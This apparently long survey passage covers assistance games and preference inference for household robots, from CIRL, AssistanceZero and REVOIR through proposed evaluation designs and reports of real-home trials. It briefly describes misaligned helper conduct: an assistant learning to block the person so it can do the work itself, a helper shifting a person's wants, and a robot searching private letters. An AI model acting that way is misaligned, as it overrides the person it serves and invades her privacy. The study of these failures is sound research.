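*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches a person and infers which reward would explain her behaviour. A robot that adopted this reward as its own would try to get itself a coffee every morning, but that is easy to fix by having it maximise the person's reward instead. The method also assumes she acts as efficiently as she would alone, which is a harder problem. Making coffee efficiently teaches the robot poorly, because she never shows it where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

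In an assistance game, Alice and Bob receive the same reward, so Alice gains when Bob understands her, and Bob gains by finding out what she wants. Teaching and asking therefore need no separate reward. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person, and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

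Suppose θ is 0.49. If she acted as if alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that began with every θ equally likely would learn only that θ is below one half, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that infers she values them about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. Such communication can also arise in training. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an agent with a partner that knew the task, and the pair began to ask and answer questions.

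Rohin Shah and colleagues took the argument further in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Many systems learn a reward first and then act on it. Shah and colleagues argue for doing both at once, because the helper can then plan around what it expects to learn. In their example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, without knowing which filling she wants. It makes the dough, which every pie needs, and waits to choose the filling until it can ask her.

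The same reasoning makes Bob careful with things he can't undo. Suppose he finds a chipped wine glass while Alice is out. There is a 90 percent chance that she would be glad to be rid of it, which is worth 4 steps to her, and a 10 percent chance that it is a keepsake whose loss would cost her 100. (These numbers are invented, as are the others about Alice and Bob below.) Throwing it away is worth

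0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 100 = −6.4 steps.

Waiting to ask Alice costs 1 step, so it is worth 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 steps. A helper that acted on its single best guess would throw the glass away, because it thinks Alice probably doesn't want it. Bob keeps it, although nobody gave him a rule about irreversible actions. But his caution depends on how likely he thinks it is that the glass is a keepsake. If he put the chance at 0.5% instead of 10%, throwing the glass away would be worth about 3.5 steps and waiting about 3.0, so he would throw it away.

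### What the reward can depend on

If the designer records enough in the state, the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) can include almost everything that a placement goal leaves out:

| What Alice wants | What the reward needs |
|---|---|
| No candles on the table when the plates arrive | A memory of which came first, kept in the state |
| Her grandmother's plates left in the cupboard | Which particular plates are on the table |
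| Her letters unread | A record in the state of what Bob has seen |
| To put out the wine glass herself | The actions a_H and a_R |

θ can then be a row of weights, one for each want, and Bob can be unsure of all of them. The original definition keeps θ fixed for the whole game, so a change of mind needs the extensions described in the previous section.

Researchers have mostly used little of this freedom. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in Fern and colleagues' earlier hidden-goal model of assistance, the helper only has to find out which goal state the person is trying to reach. They call this model a special case of their game. Such a helper can be very unsure whether Alice wants one plate or two, but it cannot consider that she might want to carry them herself.

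### Learning from a walk past the good plates

Suppose Alice needs plates for dinner. Her grandmother's good plates are 5 steps away and the everyday ones are 15. She walks past the good plates and takes the everyday ones. Bob considers two possible explanations. Alice may care only about time, or she may also want to spare the good plates, and mind using them as much as walking 30 steps. He initially gives the second explanation a probability of 0.1.

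To learn from her choice, Bob needs a model of how people choose. A common one assumes that better options are more likely but not certain:

P(choice | θ) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the choice under θ)

The sensitivity β says how strongly costs affect the choice. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the cheapest option. With β = 0.2 per step, Bob gets these figures:

| Possible want | Cost of good plates | Cost of everyday plates | Chance she takes the everyday ones |
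|---|---|---|---|
| Only time matters | 5 | 15 | 0.12 |
| Spare the good plates | 35 | 15 | 0.98 |

By Bayes' rule, his new probability that she wants to spare the good plates is

0.1 × 0.982 / (0.1 × 0.982 + 0.9 × 0.119) = 0.48.

If she makes the same detour the next day, it rises to 0.88. Alice hasn't told him anything about her grandmother, and a helper that counted only the plates that reached the table would have learned nothing from either day.

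When Bob has to fetch the plates himself, he can take the good ones, take the everyday ones, or ask her first at a cost of 2 steps and then do what she says. His expected rewards, in steps, are as follows:

| Probability that she wants them spared | Take the good plates | Take the everyday plates | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −8.0 | −15 | −8.0 |
| 0.48 | −19.3 | −15 | −11.8 |
| 0.88 | −31.5 | −15 | −15.8 |

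Bob should ask after one detour. After two, he should take the everyday plates without asking, because Alice's answer would probably only confirm what he already thinks. Asking is the best choice when the probability is between 0.1 and 0.8, but these limits apply to a single dinner. If Alice's answer holds for every later dinner, it is more useful, and Bob should be more willing to ask.

The inference depends on how accurate Bob's model of Alice is. If he allows a 20 percent chance that she didn't know the good plates were in the nearer cupboard, the first detour raises his probability to only 0.27. He should still ask, but if he couldn't, he would now take the good plates, whereas at 0.48 he would have taken the everyday ones.

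Alice may also still be learning what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan et al., 2019) points out that methods that assume people choose nearly optimally can fail when people are still learning their own preferences. If she has just moved in and is trying out both sets of plates, the helper can learn little about what she will want in a month from one dinner with the everyday ones.

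### AssistanceZero and its 10^400 goals

With two possible wants, we can do the calculation by hand. Until recently, most assistance games that researchers had solved were not much bigger. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier games with fewer than 20 possible goals and presents one with more than 10^400, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft.

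The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. θ is the finished house, given as a block type for each location. Only the person can see it. The person and the assistant both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The assistant learned to build a house when it knew the plan, but it was almost no help when the plan was hidden. They think the reward was too noisy for PPO, because the person's actions also affected it and even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of what the assistant built lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

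AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search requires the result and reward of each move, and here both depend on the hidden plan of the house. The network therefore also predicts, from everything that has happened so far, which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to compare possible actions. After each round of practice games, the researchers train the network on what happened, including the true plan of the house.

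The assistant also needed someone to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight simulated builders with them. Two that simply maximised reward behaved very unlike people, finishing about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 percent for the people. The most useful simulated builder combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. The table shows how three assistants did with it on houses they had not seen in training:

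| Assistant | House completed (%) | Builder's own actions | Built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder's actions | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Also trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

The first two assistants were trained with methods modeled on common ways of training language models. They saved the builder almost no work, while AssistanceZero saved about a quarter of it.

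Real people then built a house alone and with three assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human player. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest.

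This is good evidence that a helper can act well while very unsure of the goal. It says much less about a richer reward, because all 10^400 possibilities differ only in where blocks should end up. The reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces the number of block changes still needed to finish the house. Apart from the discount for later rewards, the rewards of a whole episode therefore add up to

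changes needed at the start − changes needed at the end.

Every way of building the same house earns the same total. If the builder wanted to put on the roof herself, or to finish the walls before the assistant started on the windows, no value of θ could express that. A θ with just two values, one for "Alice wants to put out the wine glass herself" and one for "she doesn't mind who does it", can express a preference that no plan of blocks can. Readers who are told that a helper considers a huge number of goals should therefore ask how those goals can differ.

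One of the failed attempts shows why the shared reward is worth keeping. To give PPO a clearer signal, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed or removed itself. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so it could do the work itself.

### Deciding between a question and an action

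The Minecraft assistant learns only from what the person does. A household helper can also ask, and Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published in September, study when it should. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model do roughly what Bob did with the plates:

1. It suggests several things the user might mean, in plain language, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
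2. For a possible question, it imagines the answers the user might give and how each would change the weights.
3. It estimates how much better it could act after each answer and subtracts the cost of asking and answering.
4. It asks if the result beats acting at once.

The improvement from an answer is called the value of information. For the plates it was 5.2 steps at a probability of 0.48, because Bob's best guess took 15 steps on average and knowing the answer would have reduced that to 9.8. A question that took up 6 steps of Alice's time would not have been worth asking. Other systems ask whichever question reduces their uncertainty most. Such a system might ask Alice where she bought the plates because the answer is very uncertain, even though it would make no difference to dinner.

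Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a text-based household simulation in which a helper prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The score is the share of those preferences satisfied at the end. For users it hadn't seen, REVOIR scored 56 percent with examples of other users' preferences and 49.5 percent without them. The best earlier method, which was specially trained to ask questions, scored about 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. A helper that asked at every opportunity scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR with examples.

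REVOIR asked few questions, even though each one lowered its score by only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference earns 1. Twenty questions would have lowered it by 0.01. A language model played the users, so it is still unknown whether real people would find the questions worthwhile. Even the best version left more than two fifths of the preferences unsatisfied.

Sometimes it is better to act and let the user object. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for less clarification once users could correct its answers, while the other methods needed more. With the plates, suppose Alice minds only if her guests eat off the good ones. Bob could bring those, and if she objects, spend 8 steps on her correction and on putting them back, and 15 on fetching the others. This costs

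5 + p × 23 steps,

where p is the probability that she objects. At p = 0.1 that is 7.3, slightly better than asking first. At p = 0.48 it is 16, and asking is clearly better. If he drops a plate on the way, her correction comes too late.

REVOIR's uncertainty is again mostly about the final state. In its formal model, θ determines how good that state is, and the reward subtracts penalties for reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong kind of help. The helper knows these penalties in advance, and they don't depend on θ, so it can't be unsure whether Alice would enjoy doing the job herself. Users also leave all the physical work to the helper.

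In ADAPT, for example, one preference is to serve the drinks first, but the score counts which preferences hold in the final state, which doesn't show the order unless the simulator records it. The language model can write "drinks first" as a possible want, but understanding that want helps the helper only if the score depends on the serving order.

### When the helper is sure of the wrong thing

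A helper that is unsure at first can still become certain too soon. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one left to place. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

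Suppose the person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.25 and assumes she chooses as if she were alone. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted A would certainly have done that, and someone who wanted B would have done it half the time, so the probability of A rises only to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have been certain of B and put its own at the side. They build B either way, and this happens whenever the robot initially gives B a probability above two thirds, no matter how rational it assumes she is.

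Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume the person is trying to tell it something. Someone who wanted B would have put her block on top, which leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in games where every goal has an action that signals it clearly and signalling carries no penalty, but they did not test it on people. A person who put her block at the side without thinking about the robot would mislead it, although they argue that such a robot is still easier to steer.

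Bob's difficulty is worse if his hypothesis space, the set of possibilities he considers, doesn't include what Alice wants. This is called misspecification. Suppose he gives a probability of 0 to the idea that Alice wants the good plates spared. Bayes' rule multiplies that 0 by the likelihood of the evidence, so it stays at 0 however often she walks past them. If he had started at 1 in 1,000, four detours would have raised the probability to 0.82.

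Misspecification doesn't necessarily make Bob more cautious. If he is certain that only time matters, he treats each detour as a lapse with a probability of 0.12. He sees no reason to ask about the plates, so he brings the good ones every time. Uncertainty protected the chipped wine glass, but it can protect only wants that someone included among the possibilities Bob considers, or that he can come up with himself.

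### How a helper can notice that a want is missing

If Alice cared only about time, the probability of ten detours in a row would be less than one in a billion. Bob should suspect his model if he sees them. Andreea Bobu and colleagues turned this idea into a method in 2020 in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot estimates β along with θ. If a person's action looks nearly random even under the best θ, the estimate of β is low, and the robot learns little from that action.

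In the plates example, suppose Bob considers only the time-based want, but starts with equal belief in β = 0.2 and β = 0. Under β = 0, Alice chooses at random and takes the everyday plates half the time. After two detours, the probability of β = 0 is

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.119²) ≈ 0.95.

Bob now has good reason to think his account of her choices doesn't work. He doesn't know why, since a low β fits both a want that his account leaves out and a person who isn't paying attention. He can stop drawing conclusions from which plates she takes and ask her an open question, such as why she didn't use the nearer ones. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise expect a robot to lose confidence and hold back when it sees actions it can't explain.

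In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied orders instead of actions. They show that if a person sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences, a robot that infers what she wants can do better than one that simply obeys. But this advantage can disappear if the robot's list of things she might care about is incomplete. Extra features do less damage than missing ones because they make the robot slower to conclude that her orders are mistaken.

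They also suggest a way to detect the problem early. Before a robot has learned much about someone, it has little basis for overruling her, so it should nearly always follow her first orders. If its model already favors disobeying them, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go back to obeying. So if Alice's first request to Bob is "use the white plates", and he concludes that she would be better off with the good ones, he should doubt his own reasoning and bring the white plates.

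Once Bob knows that something is missing, he has to find out what it is. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, by Bobu, Marius Wiggert and colleagues, the person teaches the robot a new feature by guiding its arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. The robot then adds the feature to its reward. Learning everything from scratch would demand too much of her, because methods that learn rewards with deep networks need far more data than end users can supply, as the Alignment Newsletter notes in its summary of the work. REVOIR's approach is more open still, because its language model can suggest any want that it can put into words. Nobody has to list the good plates in advance, but the model may not suggest them.

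These methods work only if the missing want affects what Alice does or says. Her wish to keep her letters private may never show. She opens her own desk drawer whenever she likes, and a Bob who has never considered privacy predicts her behaviour perfectly but has no sign that he shouldn't open the drawer himself. A good fit to Alice's behaviour therefore can't prove that his hypothesis space is complete, and a designer still needs to ask her about wants like this one.

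### Inferring many wants without asking about everything

A richer θ quickly becomes hard to compute with. If there are 20 things Alice might mind and 5 possible weights for each, Bob has to consider 5²⁰, or about 100 trillion, combinations. Finding the best way for both to act is harder still, because it requires working out what Alice would do under each possible θ as well as what Bob would do. Even if θ had only 10 possible values and Alice had 5 actions to choose from, there would be 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, ways to match an action to each value for a single step.

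Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that an assistance game is easier than a general problem for two players with private information, because θ is the only thing the helper doesn't know. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the person knows everything to reduce the computation by an exponential factor, and removed the assumption that she acts perfectly rationally. The learning guarantees that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for repeated games are another answer, but they require the person to follow a particular algorithm.

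Breaking θ into parts may be the most useful practical step. AssistanceZero predicts the block at each location separately, so it makes 1,100 small predictions instead of one over 10^400 possible houses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR did considerably better on ADAPT when it updated its belief about each part of the user's wants separately. But separate beliefs can miss connections between the parts. If Alice doesn't mind which plates she gets as long as they match the glasses, a separate belief about each item can't represent what she wants.

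Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use empowerment instead of inferring goals, because the list of possible goals can be long or uncertain. As with the earlier empowerment methods, Bob doesn't learn which jobs Alice would like him to do.

Bob can also learn by asking, but this takes up Alice's time. If she has to answer ten questions before dinner, she might reasonably prefer to lay the table alone. Bob will ask fewer questions if he weighs the value of the information against a penalty for asking, provided the designer sets that penalty realistically. How much Alice minds being asked could also be part of θ, so that Bob learns from her short answers that she dislikes questions.

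REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the benefit of two questions that are useful only together. It also doesn't normally count the answer's value at later dinners.

### Several residents and one reward

The original assistance game has one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave groups of people with competing objectives to future work. In a shared flat, a problem can arise even before anyone disagrees. Suppose Bob has seen Alice walk past the good plates and believes with probability 0.48 that she wants them spared. Her flatmate then comes in and takes them. If Bob treats the two as one person, his probability falls to 0.02, because someone who wanted to spare the plates would almost never have used them. Bob then nearly rules out that Alice wants the plates spared, although nothing about her has changed.

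Bob can avoid this by recognising who did what and keeping a separate θ for each resident. He still has to decide whose wants count. If sparing the plates is worth 30 steps to Alice and using them is worth 20 to her flatmate, adding up the rewards favours Alice. But adding them up treats a step of Alice's time as worth the same as a step of her flatmate's. It also gives both residents a reason to exaggerate, for example by making a long detour while Bob is watching.

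For most household matters, a simpler rule will do. The plates belong to Alice, so Bob follows her wishes about them, and he follows her flatmate's wishes about the flatmate's things. For shared matters, such as how tidy the kitchen should be, it makes more sense for Alice and her flatmate to agree on a standard than for Bob to calculate one.

### Wants that may not be a reward

All of this assumes that a reward can represent what Alice wants. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values can't be compared on one scale.

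Suppose Alice can't choose between her grandmother's plates and a chipped set that her daughter painted. Her daughter then mends the chip. Alice prefers the mended set to the chipped one, but she still can't choose between it and her grandmother's plates. No single number for each set fits all three judgements, because if the chipped set and her grandmother's plates had the same reward, the mended set would have a higher reward than both. If Bob represents her wants with a reward, he will either treat the mended set as better than her grandmother's plates or conclude that she chooses at random.

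Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think an assistant shouldn't take its objective from one person's preferences alone. They propose that it follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A household helper might have a standard of not reading other people's letters. Bob would then leave Alice's letters unread on his first day, before he had any evidence about how much she minds. He also wouldn't read the letters of a dinner guest whose θ he will never learn.

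Someone who favours assistance games can accept part of this. A designer can use the standards to limit what Bob may do and let him learn a reward for whatever they leave open, including most questions about plates. Where Alice can't compare two options, Bob can keep several rewards that all fit her choices, act when they favour the same action, and leave the decision to her when they don't. Zhi-Xuan is also one of the researchers behind REVOIR, which uses an assistance game with wants written in ordinary language, so one can find the framework useful without believing that a reward captures everything people want.

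The objection still applies to the weights. Bob can treat the 30 steps for the good plates as an estimate of what Alice would give up to spare them, and correct it as he learns more. But if she would say that her grandmother's plates shouldn't be traded for time at all, more evidence won't make that number accurate, and Bob should treat the plates as off limits until she says otherwise.

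## Testing a helper against what people want

Even a Bob who keeps several possible wants in mind and asks sensible questions may do things that Alice dislikes. To find out, researchers have to let people work with him and then ask them about it. They have done this with Watch-And-Help and two later projects that use the same simulator, but they told people what to want.

### Experiments with people in simulated homes

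Puig and colleagues ran two experiments on the same 30 Watch-And-Help tasks. In the first, six people played Alice alone, choosing objects and actions from a menu. Two people did each task, and Puig and colleagues used their average number of steps as the time the task took without help. The second was the experiment with 12 people and 90 trials mentioned earlier. Each trial paired a person with one of three helpers: a planner that worked from an inferred goal, a helper that combined planning with reinforcement learning, or a planner with a random goal.

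After each trial, people rated the helper from 1 to 7 on how well it knew the goal, how helpful it was and whether they would trust it to do its job. The three helpers ranked in the same order on these ratings as on the objective scores, and Puig and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of measure are consistent.

However, these players knew the exact goal and had instructions to hurry, so they would naturally give a high rating to a helper that saved time. The agreement shows that speedup works as a measure when people want speed, but it doesn't show that speed captures what the same people would want at home.

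The agreement is also easy to get with only three helpers. The helper with a random goal was always likely to come last, and the order of the other two would match by chance half the time.

Eight more people watched replays and rated, from 1 to 5, how much the character behaved like a human with the same goal. Characters controlled by people scored 3.72 and those controlled by the program scored 3.38, a difference that was not significant. The program can therefore reasonably stand in for a person working through a list, but these ratings are not evidence that it behaves like someone setting their own table.

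For NOPA, Puig and colleagues recruited ten people for 40 trials, in which each person worked alone or with one of three helpers. Participants didn't know which helper they had, so they couldn't favour the researchers' own method. But the only reported result is speedup, so we can't tell whether anyone found a helper irritating.

Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, did ask about one kind of irritation. GOMA is a method for deciding when a helper should speak. Before telling Alice where something is, Bob predicts how the information would change her plan:

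value of telling her = KL(her plan if she knew ‖ her plan now) − C

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions over Alice's next actions differ. C is a fixed penalty for speaking. If Alice is opening the fridge to look for plates that Bob has seen on the coffee table, telling her will change her plan a lot. If she is already walking towards the plates, the value of telling her is close to −C, so Bob keeps quiet.

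Twelve people each did five trials: one alone, one with a silent helper, one with a helper that mentioned objects at random, one with a language-model helper called CoELA, and one with GOMA. They rated each helper from 1 to 7 on four statements, including that it communicated more than necessary.

When a program played Alice, the helper that mentioned objects at random did slightly better than the silent one, because it occasionally said something useful. When people played Alice, it did no better than the silent one, because they stopped paying attention to it. They also rated it as communicating too much. The simulated Alice never stops listening, so only the experiment with people could reveal this.

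Participants preferred GOMA on all four statements. They thought only GOMA understood their goal, although CoELA inferred goals by the same method. CoELA talked mostly about its own part of the work, so a high rating for understanding may reflect what a helper says more than how well it has inferred the person's goal.

All three projects used placement goals. PARTNR's experiment with 129 people was much larger, but it assigned people their tasks too.

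### Choosing between values from a picture

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests which of several reasonable actions a robot's model chooses when the actions serve different values. In one example, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop up the water so that nobody slips, or comfort her. The benchmark contains 8,707 decisions and 59,612 candidate actions, each labeled with the value it puts first.

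Language models wrote the scenes, using details of real people from a survey covering 64 countries. They also proposed the actions, wrote how each person affected might react, and derived the labels from those reactions in a separate prompt. An image generator then drew each scene from the robot's viewpoint. Automatic checks and one researcher's review of the images reduced 16,000 scenes to the final 8,707.

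Han and colleagues tested ten models that handle both images and text and are in use in robotics. Most were small, and ChatGPT and Gemini were not among them. In the first test, each model saw the picture, some background and the list of actions, and chose the most appropriate one. It did this five times with the options in a different order. Each choice counted as a win for the chosen action's value over the values of the other actions. The researchers then gave each value a strength w, such that

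P(value i beats value j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

If safety had a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1 (invented numbers), a model would choose safety over privacy three times out of four. The models did tend to favour safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing). Privacy usually scored low.

In the second test, the researchers told the models which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65 to 80 percent of the time when that value matched their usual choice, but only 13 to 25 percent of the time when it conflicted. Random picking would have scored about 20 percent. An owner who told such a robot to put privacy first might therefore notice little difference. Misunderstanding the actions only partly explains the failures, because accuracy stayed below 30 percent even where a model had correctly identified which value an action served.

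Training helped a lot. One model with 2 billion parameters improved from 18 to 78 percent on the conflicting cases after training on other scenes from the benchmark.

Preferring safety to privacy is often right, such as when someone might slip on a wet floor. Because language models wrote the residents' reactions, the scores show which values the tested models tend to favor, but not how much the models' choices differ from what real residents would choose.

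A single choice is also weak evidence about an hour of work. Suppose Bob respects Alice's privacy in 95 percent of the decisions where it matters, and an hour contains 40 of them (again invented). If the decisions are independent, the chance that he respects it throughout is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The benchmark gives the model a list of actions, but Bob has to think of them himself. GPT-5 made perfect choices but poor plans in the privacy tests, which shows how much this difference can matter. A picture also doesn't show what happens next, such as whether Bob closes the drawer at once or keeps looking, or whether he goes back to it tomorrow after Alice has objected.

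### A test that starts from people's own wants

To judge a helper for the home, we could run a study like this:

1. Ask people for chores they want done that week, in their own homes or in a simulated copy that contains their own things. Write the placement list for scoring only, and don't tell anyone to hurry.
2. Before the helper starts, ask each person what she would mind, which jobs she wants to keep, and whether there is anything she wouldn't trade for any amount of time.
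3. Have the same people do similar chores alone, with the helper under test, and with a plain helper that pursues only the placement list. Randomise the order, and don't tell people which helper they have.
4. Log order and manner, side effects, privacy, who did each job, and the response to changed goals, and report each one separately.
5. Show people pairs of runs with equal placement scores. Ask which run they would rather have had, and how many extra steps they would accept to get it.
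6. Ask for ratings, show each person the log, and ask again. Then repeat the questions from step 2.
7. Continue for several weeks, and finally let each person decide whether the helper comes back.

The log matters because people can't object to something they don't know about. If Bob looks in the desk drawer while Alice is in the kitchen, she may rate him as highly as if he had helped carefully. The drop in her rating after she sees the log measures what she had missed.

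Researchers should ask Alice what she wants both before and after Bob helps her. If they ask only beforehand, they may miss things she doesn't yet know she wants, such as having the wine glass put out. But if they ask only afterwards, they can't tell whether Bob has changed what she wants, perhaps in a way that makes his job easier. They should keep both sets of answers and note what he said and did in between.

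Real runs will rarely tie exactly, so the researchers can stage the pairs in a simulator. With 12 people, at least 10 must prefer the same run for the result to pass the usual 5 percent significance test (two-sided). Such a result is useful for choosing a helper's default behaviour, but once Bob works for Alice, her answer matters more than the majority's.

In Watch-And-Help's experiments, the times without help came from the six people in the first experiment, so a speedup could partly reflect differences between people. The GOMA study avoids this by having the same people work with and without help. This also lets participants say whether they would rather have done the job alone, which speedup doesn't measure.

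If a study alternates days with and without help, Bob can get credit for harm he caused. Suppose he moves Alice's reading glasses on Monday and she spends 15 extra steps looking for them on Tuesday, when he is away. The search makes her day without help look slower, so Bob seems more useful. Researchers can reduce the problem by alternating whole weeks, or they can count any search for something Bob moved against the day he moved it.

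Some of the measures already exist. BEHAVIOR's disarrangement metrics can help measure side effects. Smart Help's metrics measure whether someone needed help, so the researchers running the study still have to ask her whether she wanted it.

Detecting rare breaches takes far more trials than most studies with people can provide. If a helper commits no breach in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. GOMA's experiment had 60 trials. Even if one helper had done all 60 without opening a private drawer, it might still open one in 5 percent of episodes, or about once every three weeks if it worked daily. If it opened none in 500 simulated episodes, the limit would fall to 0.6 percent. It makes sense to measure the rate of breaches in simulation and use studies with people to learn how much they mind them.

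### A score sheet for the four runs

Here is how the four runs from the running example might look on such a sheet, using invented entries. Alice has said she wants her grandmother's plates left alone, her letters kept private and the wine glass left to her.

| Measure | Careful help | Heirloom plates | Searched drawer | Alice pushed aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at which the list first holds | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
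| Speedup | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Order and manner | As asked | As asked | As asked | As asked |
| Objects used against her wishes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Private things seen | None | None | Her letters | None |
| Jobs she wanted but Bob did | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Response to a changed goal | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Her rating before seeing the log (1–7) | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
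| Her rating after seeing the log (1–7) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Alice didn't change her mind in any of these runs, so the entry on the sheet has to be "not tested". A zero for errors would suggest that Bob had coped well with a change that never happened. The same applies if a simulator doesn't record what Bob sees.

Someone comparing many helpers may want to reduce the sheet to one number. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for each step saved and 15 points for meeting each of four other criteria: order and manner, Alice's wishes about objects, her privacy, and leaving her the jobs she wants. Careful help saves 40 steps and meets all four criteria, so it earns 40 + 60 = 100 points. Each of the other three runs loses 15 points, for a total of 85.

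This total is reasonable if Alice would wait up to 15 steps to keep Bob out of her desk, as in the earlier example. But suppose the letters are from her hospital, and she says no amount of time saved would make up for Bob seeing them. A slower helper that stays out of the desk and takes 80 steps earns 20 + 60 = 80 points, which ranks it below the helper that saw her letters.

Averaging makes the breach even harder to notice. Over 20 evenings, suppose one helper gives careful help 19 times and searches the drawer once, while another never opens the drawer but takes 61 steps every time:

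| Helper | Calculation | Average score | Drawer searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the drawer once | (19 × 100 + 85) / 20 | 99.25 | 1 |
| Takes one step longer | 39 + 60 | 99.00 | 0 |

Anyone who saw only the averages would choose the first helper. Averaging over households can mislead in the same way if most people don't mind what Bob did but one person minds very much.

A safer method is to treat whatever Alice won't trade as a condition the helper must meet, and to use a total only to compare helpers that meet it. The weights in that total should come from her answers about extra steps. The condition needs careful wording, because a rule that disqualifies a helper for one accidental glimpse of an envelope might leave her with no helper. She could accept a glimpse but rule out opening the drawer. The number of breaches should still appear next to the total, so that a reader can disagree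 with the designer's choice of condition.

### Home robots on trial in real homes

Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes results that the California company Figure published in September 2026. Figure's humanoid robots were tested on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where they had not been trained. They completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour.

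A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The trials took place in unfamiliar homes, which are a much harder test than a laboratory kitchen. But these are the company's own figures, and they measure only whether the robot finished. A robot could fold all the towels in a way the owner dislikes, or knock something over on the way to the bed, and the trial would still count as a success.

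A pilot scheme run by Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, is closer to the first step of the study above because its customers have real homes to clean. According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, the scheme is open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour. Remote technicians supervise the robots through virtual-reality goggles and take over when one gets stuck. Tau's chief executive says people mostly still direct where the robot vacuums.

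If a technician chooses what to clean, a satisfied customer is partly rating the technician. A score sheet for such a trial should therefore record how much of the work a remote person did. It should also record what the cameras captured, because Tau trains its AI on the video, and Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, points out that it could include receipts and bills. Repeat bookings would be a useful measure of satisfaction, although households that accept an invitation to try a robot probably mind its presence less than most.

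Reports disagree about whether a household robot trial in Wuhan, China, had begun. On 7 June 2026, Shen and Du (2026) reported in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that the first 100 SeeLight S1 robots had entered household testing. A day later, People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported that a free trial of 100 robots, apparently the same one, was planned for the third quarter of the year. In the demonstration that Shen and Du describe, a robot served breakfast in under eight minutes in a model apartment, where it did not have to deal with anyone's own belongings or habits.

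The historian Emily Kate Genatowski lived with a humanoid robot for a year, much longer than any of the experiments with people above. In *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»*, Alvy (2026) reports from her talk that the robot broke crockery, weighed 60 kilograms, and no company would insure it. We can't estimate how often robots break plates from one household. A log of side effects would record the broken crockery but not the lack of insurance, so a long trial should also ask people open questions about what living with the robot was like.
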